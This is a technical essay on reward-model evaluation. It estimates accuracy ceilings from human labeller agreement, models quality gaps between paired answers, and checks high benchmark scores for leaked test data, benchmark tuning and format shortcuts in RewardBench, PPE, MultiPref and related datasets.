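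Screening labellers doesn't guarantee high agreement. OpenAI gave a screening test to its training labellers but not to the separate group, which agreed more often. Agreement also varies with the type of task. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, collected four judgements per pair and compared each person's choice with those of the others. Average agreement ranged from about 60 to 74 percent across task categories. *HREF*'s judges could declare a tie, so these rates don't fit the formulas above, which allow only two choices.

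The summary data offers a rough check on where in the range the true ceiling lies. Stiennon and colleagues had labels from three people for some pairs. Replacing one person's label with the majority of the three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If people either all agreed on a pair or split evenly, the rate would have stayed at 72. Equal error on every pair predicts a rise to about 78 percent, and the bell-curve assumption predicts about 75.5. The actual rate falls between these two predictions, which suggests a ceiling of roughly 80 to 83 percent for these summaries. The margins of error on the agreement rates are a few points wide, so we can't tell which assumption is better, but the increase is evidence against a ceiling close to the agreement rate.

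A reward model that reaches the human agreement rate has therefore not necessarily reached its limit. On news summaries, OpenAI's larger reward model matched 66.5 percent of labels despite never having trained on news, while the labellers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. The ceiling could have been as high as 79 percent.

### RewardBench's ceiling of 60 to 70 percent

Lambert and colleagues, citing another paper on reward modelling, write that accuracy on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and OpenAI's summaries is known to reach a maximum of between 60 and 70 percent, because people disagree about the labels. Their own results contradict this claim. The Unified reward model scored 73.2 percent on the summaries, and the best models scored even higher on both the summaries and Anthropic's helpful pairs. With 9,000 pairs of summaries, the standard error of a score near 73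 percent is about half a point, so chance can't explain a score more than three points above the supposed limit.

The range of 60 to 70 percent looks much more like a range of agreement rates than a range of ceilings. If two people agree 60 percent of the time, the ceiling can be as high as 72 percent, and if they agree 70 percent of the time, it can be as high as 82 percent. The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if labelers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

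Early reward models scored in this range. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gives accuracies of 57.4 to 67.5 percent for OpenAI's summary models on different parts of the data, and 64.8 percent for a replication. A reader comparing those scores with agreement rates near 70 percent could easily have concluded that the models had little left to learn.

A valid accuracy score can also set a minimum for the ceiling, and so for the agreement rate. The best reported score on the Chatbot Arena votes is 77.3 percent. If that score is valid, the ceiling there must be at least about 77 percent, and the upper bound implies that two visitors who both expressed a preference would agree at least 65 percent of the time.

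### Noise estimates from software

Asking a second person to judge thousands of pairs is expensive, so some researchers estimate label noise with software instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged (%) |
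|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44 |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09 |
| Anthropic HH | People | 321,600 | 38.97 |
| SHP | Reddit votes | 355,456 | 47.77 |

These figures can't be used as e in the formulas. If 39 percent of the HH labels were wrong, the ceiling would be 61 percent, but reward models have scored above 70 percent on both the helpful and the harmless pairs. If 48 percent of the SHP labels were wrong, the ceiling would be 52 percent, but the best score on the filtered SHP pairs is 80.9 percent.

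This may be partly because Pan and colleagues treat each sample as a single answer with its own rating. In a preference pair, a good answer can lose to a better one, and a poor answer can beat a worse one. Both labels are correct as comparisons but look wrong when the program evaluates each answer alone. HelpSteer's labels suit this method better because they began as ratings of single answers.

A low estimate doesn't show that people would agree with the labels, either. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and labels that one model produces consistently can be easy to predict without matching what people prefer. The estimates are more useful for choosing which examples to recheck by hand. Pan and colleagues argue that the chance of a wrong label differs from one example to the next, and the varying splits among labellers also suggest this.

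### Correcting an observed score

With an estimate of e, it is possible to work back from a model's observed accuracy to its accuracy against the majority answers, a. The model matches a label if both favour the majority answer, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both favour the other one, which has probability (1 − a)e. Adding these gives

observed accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

and therefore

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

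The result depends strongly on e, as the table shows. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, an e of 0.16 corresponds to 73 percent agreement and an e of 0.245 to 63 percent.

| Observed accuracy (%) | a if e = 0.10 (%) | a if e = 0.16 (%) | a if e = 0.245 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63 | 65 | 70 |
| 65 | 69 | 72 | 79 |
| 70 | 75 | 79 | 89 |
| 75 | 81 | 87 | 99 |

An observed 70 percent could therefore come from a model that misses a quarter of the majority answers or one that misses about a tenth. The formula can also reveal a bad estimate of e. The best model on Anthropic's helpful pairs scored 75.7 percent, and with e = 0.245 its corrected accuracy is slightly above 100 percent. The more plausible explanation is that the crowdworkers' labels are more predictable than the 63 percent agreement rate suggests, though sampling error could also account for such a small excess.

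A more serious problem is that the correction requires the model's errors to be independent of the label errors, and both tend to be more common on close pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 65 percent on hard comparisons and about 95 percent on comparisons the researchers had discussed. Bai and colleagues plotted their reward model's accuracy against the margin between its two scores. For a model trained only on helpfulness, accuracy rose with the margin much as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Some of that pattern comes from noisy labels, which lower measured accuracy on close pairs even when the model is right, but the model is also likely to find those pairs harder.

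Suppose half the pairs in a test are clear, with 95 percent of people choosing the same answer, and half are close, with a 55 to 45 split. The average chance of a wrong label is then 25 percent. Suppose also that a reward model picks the majority answer on 95 percent of the clear pairs and 65 percent of the close ones, so a, its share across all pairs, is 80 percent.

| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Whole test |
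|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the majority (%) | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| Model's accuracy against the majority, a (%) | 95 | 65 | 80 |
| Observed accuracy (%) | 90.5 | 51.5 | 71 |
| Agreement between two people (%) | 90.5 | 50.5 | 70.5 |

Putting 71 percent and e = 0.25 into the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 92 percent, which is 12 points too high. The model does well on clear pairs, where the labels are reliable, and this raises its observed score above what the formula gives for an 80 percent model. Someone who knew only the agreement rate and assumed the same error rate for every pair would estimate e at 0.18 and get 83 percent. That result is closer only by accident, because underestimating e partly cancels the formula's overcorrection.

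When a model does better on the pairs that people find clear, the corrected figure is too high for any given e, so it is best read as an optimistic estimate. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that matches noisy labels closely enough must also put most pairs in the right order, but their result applies only if the model matches more than 85 percent of the labels. For most of the human comparisons measured so far, the ceiling is too low for any model to meet that condition.

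### Disagreement that isn't error

All of this treats a label as wrong if it differs from the majority, but a person who prefers a short answer when most people prefer a long one hasn't made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how often disagreements are of this kind. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had been released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four people compared the two answers in each pair and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the differences in ratings to work out preferences for about 12,000 pairs. The public release had left out some of these pairs because the raters disagreed too much.

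A pair counted as diverging if people disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had either called it a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some people strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

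The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
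| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4 | 4 |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5 | 4 |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20 | 0 |
| Factual errors or broken answers | 14 | 24 |

In one pair, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. No fact would settle which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements.

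The evidence is good but not conclusive. Three of the researchers checked the categories by classifying 50 new examples from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference in length can also influence a careless choice, for instance when a labeller skims a long answer and misses its mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI agreed on about 95 percent of comparisons after discussing them, which suggests that people can resolve many disagreements about summaries, although some may have deferred to a colleague without changing their minds.

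Clearer instructions can also reduce disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images as well as text, revised its labelling instructions after several trials, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63 to 75 percent. Instructions can help people notice errors, but they can also lead everyone to favour brevity over detail, which raises the ceiling by replacing people's own preferences with those of whoever wrote the instructions.

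The ceiling formulas are the same whether disagreement comes from carelessness or taste, since a model that sees only the prompt and the answers has no information about who will judge them. A high corrected accuracy, a, means that the model usually picks the better answer if careless labels caused the disagreement, or the answer the larger group prefers if people have different tastes. A model with information about the individual user could in principle exceed the ceiling.

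### Removing disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests in which a language model judges chatbots use only pairs on which people agree. Such judges usually pick a winner even when people are divided. In MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 73.1 percent of the pairs on which people agreed and 76.0 percent of those where people had strong but opposing preferences. Of the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test made from real requests, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and in all 21 the judge preferred the answer that complied. A chatbot with a cautious but defensible policy would lose points for refusing.

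Applying the same rule to a reward model benchmark would raise its ceiling. If each label has a 24.5 percent chance of differing from the majority, three people will all choose the same answer on about 45 percent of pairs. That answer will be the majority's about 97 percent of the time, so keeping only these pairs raises the ceiling from 75.5 to about 97 percent. The rule works less well on pairs that divide people evenly, because three people will agree on a quarter of those by chance, leaving labels that look certain but are random.

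Filtering also changes what the test measures. The pairs it removes are often about length, format, refusals and unclear requests, which chatbot developers have to decide how to handle. A reward model could do very well on the remaining pairs and still push a chatbot firmly towards one side of every disputed question.

There is some evidence that reward models score two answers far apart even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when people agreed on a preference, and by 1.34 points when people strongly preferred opposite answers. They also tested whether small margins could identify the most divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

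They then trained a reward model to predict a range of likely ratings for each answer instead of a single score. It scored 0.615 on the same measure. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for the best standard model. Only a test that includes disputed pairs, each judged by several people, could have shown the difference between the two models.

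## Allowing for how easy the pairs are

A reward model can score badly on a test with perfect labels if the two answers in each pair are close in quality. People also disagree most about close pairs, so small quality gaps and label noise usually occur together, and either could cause a score of 70 percent on natural pairs. A developer can reduce the noise by asking more people to judge each pair, but needs a better reward model to rank more of the close pairs correctly.

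### A worked example with perfect labels

Suppose every answer has a true quality, every label is right, and a reward model's score for an answer is its true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error on one answer is independent of the error on the other. The model gets a pair wrong when the difference between the two errors outweighs the quality gap. That difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If g is the quality gap, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

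accuracy = Φ(g / √2)

The model orders answers 3 units apart correctly 98 percent of the time and answers 0.5 units apart correctly 64 percent of the time. If nine pairs in ten have the wide gap and the rest have the narrow one, it scores 95 percent. If only one pair in five has the wide gap, it scores 71 percent. The difference comes entirely from the mix of pairs, since the model is the same and every label is right.

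The next table shows the accuracy of three reward models with different error sizes.

| Quality gap | Error of 0.5 (%) | Error of 1 (%) | Error of 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 64 | 57 |
| 1 | 92 | 76 | 64 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 92 | 76 |
| 3 | almost 100 | 98 | 86 |

Halving the error from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy by less than 2 points when the gap is 3, but by 16 points when the gap is 1. A test full of lopsided pairs therefore does little to separate two good models. Extremely close pairs also separate them poorly. At a gap of 0.1, models with errors of 1 and 0.5 would score 53 and 56 percent.

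The table also shows that accuracy depends only on the ratio of the gap to the error. A model with an error of 1 on pairs 0.5 apart gets the same 64 percent as a model with an error of 2 on pairs 1 apart, so a reader can't tell from a low score alone whether the pairs were close or the model was poor.

Noisy labels make this even harder. Suppose the labeler's errors in judging quality are as large as the reward model's and independent of them. On pairs 0.5 units apart, the labeler and the model each pick the better answer 64 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would then match 64 percent of the labels, while the imperfect one would match 54 percent. On pairs 3 units apart, the imperfect model would match 97 percent.

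### Right and wrong answers from the same model

To see how much this happens in practice, we need pairs that are hard to tell apart but whose labels don't depend on opinion. PPE includes such pairs alongside its Chatbot Arena votes. Frick and colleagues built these pairs from five existing tests whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming), and IFEval (following precise instructions).

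1. They took 500 prompts from each test, or all of them if there were fewer, and had a language model answer each prompt 32 times. They repeated this with four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.
2. They marked every answer right or wrong with the test's own checking method, such as running a program to see whether it passes a set of trials.
3. They dropped prompts that a model always got right or always got wrong. With some exceptions, they also dropped those with fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent right answers. This removes very easy prompts, as well as some on which a model guessed the right option after nonsensical reasoning.
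4. They kept up to 128 prompts for each model on each test, 2,555 in all. From the answers to each prompt they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a reward model can't pick the right answer by recognising the better chatbot, as it can on much of RewardBench's Chat section. The wrong answers also contain mistakes that the answering model made on its own.

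| Reward model or judge (2024) | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 as a judge | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| ArmoRM | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 70 | 57 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
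| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |

Almost all of these labels are right, so the ceiling is close to 100 percent, but the best mean accuracy was 69 percent. Three reward models score nearly the same here as on the Chatbot Arena votes: Athene-RM-70B (69 here, 66.6 on the votes), ArmoRM (61 and 60.6), and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (56 and 56.6). This is partly a coincidence, because the prompts are very different. Still, label noise can't be the whole reason for low scores if models score about as low when almost all the labels are right.

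The mathematics pairs in RewardBench and PPE both use questions from MATH, and both sets have reliable labels, but ArmoRM got 98.7 percent of the pairs right in RewardBench and 71 percent in PPE. A reward model may be able to recognise the reference solution in RewardBench by its style, whereas in PPE it has to find the mistake.

The programming results are more surprising. ArmoRM scored 96.3 percent on RewardBench's Python pairs and 54 percent on MBPP-Plus, even though the two programs in a RewardBench pair often differ by only one or two tokens, which sounds harder than comparing two programs that a model wrote separately. One possible explanation is that nearly identical programs share most of whatever misleads the reward model, so the errors in their scores largely cancel. Programs written separately can differ in length, comments and layout, any of which could move the scores. In the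 worked example, if the two errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference would fall from 1.41 to 0.45, and accuracy on pairs 0.5 apart would rise from 64 to 87 percent.

Length seems to affect scores on MBPP-Plus. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name always favours the longer answer, scored 31 percent there. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore have scored about 69 percent, more than any model in the table except OffsetBias. Reward models that favour long answers would lose points on these pairs even if they could detect bugs.

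The two answers in one of PPE's correctness pairs can also differ widely in quality and still be hard to tell apart. A user who needs the right answer may find the wrong one worthless, however similar the two look. On GPQA's science questions, a reward model may have to come close to solving the problem itself, and no model in the table scored above 63 percent. In the terms of the worked example, the gap is wide, but the model's error may also be large.

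### Chatbots trained with DPO

Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 97.5 percent on Chat and 52.8 percent on Prior Sets. The ceiling isn't the main limit on its Prior Sets score, because other reward models reached about 75 percent on the same pairs with the same labels. Among the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues list, the nine chatbots trained with DPO scored between 48 and 56 percent on Prior Sets, while the eight dedicated reward models scored between 71 and 75.

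Training on matching data is an obvious explanation. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot of the same name, reports scores that suggest how large the effect can be. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the creators of the SHP data, scored 75.7 percent on SHP and 54.7 on OpenAI's summaries. A reward model from the Open Assistant project scored 55.0 on SHP and 71.7 on the summaries. SteamSHP-XL was about 21 points ahead on SHP and 17 behind on the summaries, so a score on either set alone is a poor measure of general ability.

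However, some models did well on Prior Sets without that help. Starling-RM-34B, which was not trained on the training portions of these sets, scored 71.4 percent. Among general chatbots acting as judges, GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.6 percent and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 70.4 percent. The table compares Tulu with Starling and with RM-Mistral-7B, which had the highest Prior Sets score on the list.

| | Tulu 2 DPO 70B (%) | Starling-RM-34B (%) | RM-Mistral-7B (%) |
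|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 51.6 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| HHH | 58.4 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| SHP (filtered) | 45.4 | 67.1 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI summaries | 55.8 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Prior Sets average | 52.8 | 71.4 | 75.3 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 63.9 | 71.9 | 68.0 |

Familiar data could explain the 14-point gap between Starling and RM-Mistral on SHP, since Starling does better on the summaries and the MT-Bench votes. It can't be the main reason for the 19-point gap between Tulu and Starling on the Prior Sets average. Label noise can't be the main reason for that gap either, because Tulu is 29 points behind Starling on HHH, which is curated.

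Tulu does much better on the MT-Bench votes, where people compared answers from chatbots. That suggests the kind of text is causing the trouble. If the answer is a Reddit comment that neither the trained chatbot nor its starting version would write, comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it may reveal little about its quality. Lambert and colleagues do not settle on a cause and say that understanding these older test sets needs substantial research.

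Tulu's score on Chat may also be somewhat inflated, because Tulu wrote the chosen answers in 95 of the 358 pairs and the implicit reward tends to be high for text that the chatbot is likely to produce. But Tulu got only about nine Chat pairs wrong, and even if all nine were among the other 263 pairs, it would have scored 96.6 percent on those. Its high score therefore comes mostly from pairs that other chatbots wrote, and those pairs have wide quality gaps and a familiar style.

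### Hard pairs in curated tests

Curated pairs aren't always easy. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9 percent on RewardBench's Chat section but 57.2 percent on Chat Hard, and its scores on the Chat Hard subsets show where it failed.

| Subset of Chat Hard | Pairs | Starling-RM-34B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 91.9 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 91.0 |
| LLMBar Adversarial, similar instruction from the collection | 134 | 31.3 |
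| LLMBar Adversarial, similar instruction from GPT-4 | 92 | 39.1 |
| LLMBar Adversarial, unhelpful answer from GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6 |
| LLMBar Adversarial, written by hand | 46 | 47.8 |

The pairs in MT-Bench Hard have a narrower gap in GPT-4's ratings than those in Chat, and Starling's accuracy on them was 5 points lower, although 37 pairs are too few to measure such a difference well. Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs taken together was about 43 percent, which a narrow gap can't explain. As the gap shrinks to zero, random errors bring accuracy down to 50 percent and no further. If the wrong answer's score also includes a bonus b for some misleading feature, the formula becomes

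accuracy = Φ((g − b) / √2)

and accuracy falls below 50 percent whenever b is larger than the quality gap. For someone who reads the instruction carefully, the gap in these pairs is wide, because the wrong answer responds to a different request.

Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the original, partly because the questions are harder and partly because each has four answers instead of two. Comparing domains within RewardBench 2 keeps the format mostly the same. Malik and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.2 percent on Focus and 40.3 percent on Precise Instruction Following. If the three comparisons on each prompt were independent, these scores would correspond to about 98 and 74 percent on ordinary pairs. Label noise is a poor explanation for the lower score, because a program checked whether each answer followed the rule added to the Precise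 Instruction Following prompt.

The same domain can also be easy for one model and hard for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored 80.5 percent on Focus, well below Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. But it scored 61.9 percent on Precise Instruction Following, 22 points above Skywork, and 89.8 percent on mathematics, against Skywork's 70.5. "Easy" and "hard" are therefore only rough descriptions of a test, because its difficulty depends on the reward model's strengths as well as on the pairs.

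### Accuracy by strength of preference

Some datasets record how much better the labeller thought the chosen answer was, so readers can see how accuracy changes as the gap narrows. For *Llama 2*, people compared answers and rated the better one significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (including when they were unsure). Meta trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on pairs left out of training.

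| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better (%) | Better (%) | Slightly better (%) | Negligibly better or unsure (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

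On the safety pairs, the safety model's accuracy ranges from 94.3 to 55.3 percent within one dataset, a gap as large as that between a good score on a curated benchmark and a poor one on ordinary human comparisons. The plain average of its four scores is 72.9 percent, but its overall score is 64.5, so close pairs must make up much of the test. If 70 percent of the pairs were labeled "significantly better", 20 percent "better" and 10 percent "slightly better", the same model would score about 88 percent.

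These figures don't separate the quality gap from label noise. The paper reports that people also agree more often about pairs with more distinct answers, so the labels get noisier as the gap narrows. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs partly solves this problem. When people called one answer significantly more helpful, the helpfulness model agreed with them 80.7 percent of the time and the safety model 64.6 percent. The labels are the same for both, so the 16-point difference comes from the models.

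*Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. This is plausible if the goal is to avoid bad answers, since preferring a much worse answer does more harm than misordering two similar ones. But a policy that has already improved may write few bad answers. A reward model used for best-of-n would then have to choose among good ones, so its accuracy on close pairs would matter more.

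Meta's breakdown is from 2023, and newer reward models could show a different pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which record preferences on a seven-level scale from significantly worse to significantly better. Its reward model also learns how large a difference in scores corresponds to each level. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact level 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. This shows that a reward model can learn something about the size of a preference. These results can't be compared directly with Meta's because they don't give the share of pairs ranked correctly at each level. The middle of the scale means that the answers are about equal, so a prediction one level off from "slightly better" may not identify a better answer, and a prediction two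 levels off can still rank the pair correctly.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report Easy, Normal and Hard scores on another benchmark, RM-Bench. Those labels describe whether the style of the answers helps or misleads the reward model, so they can't be used to tell wide quality gaps from narrow ones.

### Scores sorted by label noise and quality gap

The table below groups some of the scores by how reliable the labels are and how easy it is to tell the answers apart. ArmoRM has a score in all four groups.

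| | Wide gap | Narrow gap, or a difference that is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean labels** | RewardBench Chat: ArmoRM 96.9, Tulu 2 DPO 70B 97.5 | PPE correctness pairs: ArmoRM 61, best model in 2024 69 |
| **Noisy labels** | Filtered SHP: ArmoRM 74.7, best model in 2024 80.9. *Llama 2* helpfulness pairs, significantly better: 80.7 | Chatbot Arena votes: ArmoRM 60.6, Skywork-Reward-V2 77.3. *Llama 2* helpfulness pairs, negligibly better or unsure: 54.7 |

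ArmoRM's accuracy falls 36 points between the two groups with clean labels, but less than one point between PPE's correctness pairs and the Arena votes. The smaller drop doesn't show that label noise is harmless, because the two tests have different prompts and some Arena pairs have wide gaps, which would raise the score and hide part of the damage.

More recent votes show that accuracy on ordinary comparisons can vary widely. *DualEval* (2026), which describes a method for comparing language models, checked two reward models against 891 human votes, excluding ties. A publicly available reward model matched 57.3 percent of the votes on coding and 70.8 percent on mathematics. A proprietary one matched 73.9 and 87.5 percent, respectively. There were only 120 mathematics pairs, so sampling error alone could move the 87.5 percent figure by about 6 points either way. That figure is still high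 for agreement with single votes, perhaps because many of the pairs had one answer that voters could tell was wrong. Neither these votes nor the Arena votes in PPE come with a measure of the quality gap between answers, so it is unknown how many of the pairs were close.

Good data with noisy labels and a wide quality gap are scarce, because people seldom disagree when one answer is much better. Neither example in the table is ideal, since a large difference in Reddit votes may reflect popularity more than quality, and Meta's labels for significantly better answers are probably fairly clean. We can still estimate a score for this group. If a reward model orders 98 percent of wide pairs correctly, and someone reverses a tenth of the labels at random, the model will match about 88 percent of the resulting labels.

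There is a more serious shortage of cleanly labelled pairs in which the two responses are close in quality. PPE's pairs cover questions whose answers a program can check, but not, for example, two good complaint letters where one is slightly better. Labelling pairs like that cleanly would take several judgements each. MultiPref has four per pair, and each annotator also said whether the preference was clear or slight.

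*ResponseRank* (2025) used this information to train reward models, and found that agreement among the four people was a useful sign of how strong a preference was. Training on it raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3 points over a standard Bradley-Terry model. For testing, the useful pairs would be those in which all four people slightly preferred the same answer. Some of these agreements would be due to chance, so these pairs would need further judgements before their labels counted as clean.

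## Checking a high score for leaked test data, shortcuts and wrong labels

Noisy labels and close pairs lower a reward model's score, but other faults in a test can raise it without improving the model's judgement. The model may have trained on the test prompts, pick out the chosen answers by their length or format, or match wrong labels.

### Test prompts in the training data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a leak that the makers of RewardBench had pointed out. About 5,000 prompts in the Skywork training data seemed to overlap with the benchmark. These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which a large Llama model wrote both the users' requests and the answers. The RewardBench team suspected that the Llama model had trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them.

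The team's software searches for runs of 7 to 13 words that appear in both the training data and the test pairs. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own training data and two other popular training sets.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |
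| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Liu and colleagues then retrained their two reward models on the cleaned data. Scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. They suggest that the models may have learned preferences from the deleted pairs that conflict with those in RewardBench, but they didn't test this.

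The leak probably had little effect because only prompts leaked, not labels. The Magpie pairs had their own answers, which ArmoRM had ranked, so training on them didn't reveal which of RewardBench's two answers was chosen. Also, the same Llama model scored only 86.9 after training on Preference 700K, even though that dataset overlaps with more of RewardBench than the Skywork data does.

Even a leak of the labels could not have raised the larger model's score much. The 673 matching prompts amount to about 23 percent of RewardBench's 2,985 curated pairs. If the model had memorised the right answer to every one of them, it would still have needed to rank about 92 percent of the other pairs correctly to score 93.8. (This ignores the different weights of the sections.)

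Anyone with access to the training data can check for leakage by searching it for the test pairs, then comparing the model's accuracy on the pairs that match with its accuracy on the rest of the same subset. A search for shared words will miss paraphrases, and outsiders can't search private training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes its test pairs from the official validation portions of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. This lowers the risk of leakage but depends on every developer having left those portions out.

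### Tuning to the benchmark

Developers can also fit a reward model to a benchmark without training on any of its text. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and the best beat the second best by 0.1 points. After they filtered the training data further, their larger model scored 96.8. They didn't release that version and said it was unclear whether such scores came from overfitting or from a better reward signal.

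Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely correlated for outside models than for the models they had trained themselves. They read this as potential "metric capture", meaning that developers across the field had optimised for the first benchmark. Outside models also differ more in design and training data, which could weaken the correlation even without such optimisation. The finding is a good reason to test models on new prompts, but it doesn't show that any particular model's score is inflated.

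### Scores above the ceiling on natural pairs

On natural pairs, a score can be too high to believe. If the ceiling is 75 percent and a tenth of the votes leaked into the training data, a model that memorised those votes and was otherwise perfect would score 77.5 percent. A score above the ceiling by more than sampling error therefore means that either the estimate of the ceiling is wrong or the model had information about the labels.

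Liu and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 77.3 percent on PPE's Chatbot Arena votes. Sampling error on this many votes is less than half a point, so luck can't explain the model's lead over 2024 reward models.

A score of 77.3 is within the upper bound on the ceiling only if two Arena voters would agree at least about 65 percent of the time. PPE can't be used to check this because it has only one vote per pair. If voters agreed 70 percent of the time, the bell-curve estimate of the ceiling would be 78, so 77.3 would be close to the best possible score.

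The same model also leads on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts came from unreleased conversations, which is evidence that the improvement is real. Nothing here shows that the votes leaked, but searching the training data for PPE's conversations and testing the model on votes cast after its release would help settle the matter. Training on other Arena votes would be legitimate.

### How a model can recognise the right solution in RewardBench

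*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, while the wrong solution always puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would score 100 percent on these pairs.

Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. In the case they highlight, accuracy fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent. A model that relied only on the box would have fallen to zero, so this one also responded to the content.

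The worked example in the previous section can be used to estimate roughly how much the format helped. Suppose the quality gap between the two answers is g, and the format adds a fixed bonus b to the score of the answer that has it. Accuracy is then Φ((g + b) / √2) when the better answer has the format and Φ((g − b) / √2) after the swap. Setting these to 95 and 73 percent gives a g of about 1.6 and a b of about 0.7. Without the bonus, accuracy would be about 87 percent. This estimate assumes every pair is equally hard, but it suggests that about 8 points of a 95 percent score on these pairs could come from recognising the format.

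*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to the same pairs. People tend to skip steps when they write solutions, so the right answers are usually shorter than the wrong ones. Comparing each right answer with only one wrong answer is also a weak test. The paper's replacement, RewardMATH, has 483 problems, each with one right solution and nine wrong ones from a pool of 14 language models. The reward model must give the right solution the highest score. GPT-4 rewrote the right solutions to make them look more like the wrong ones.

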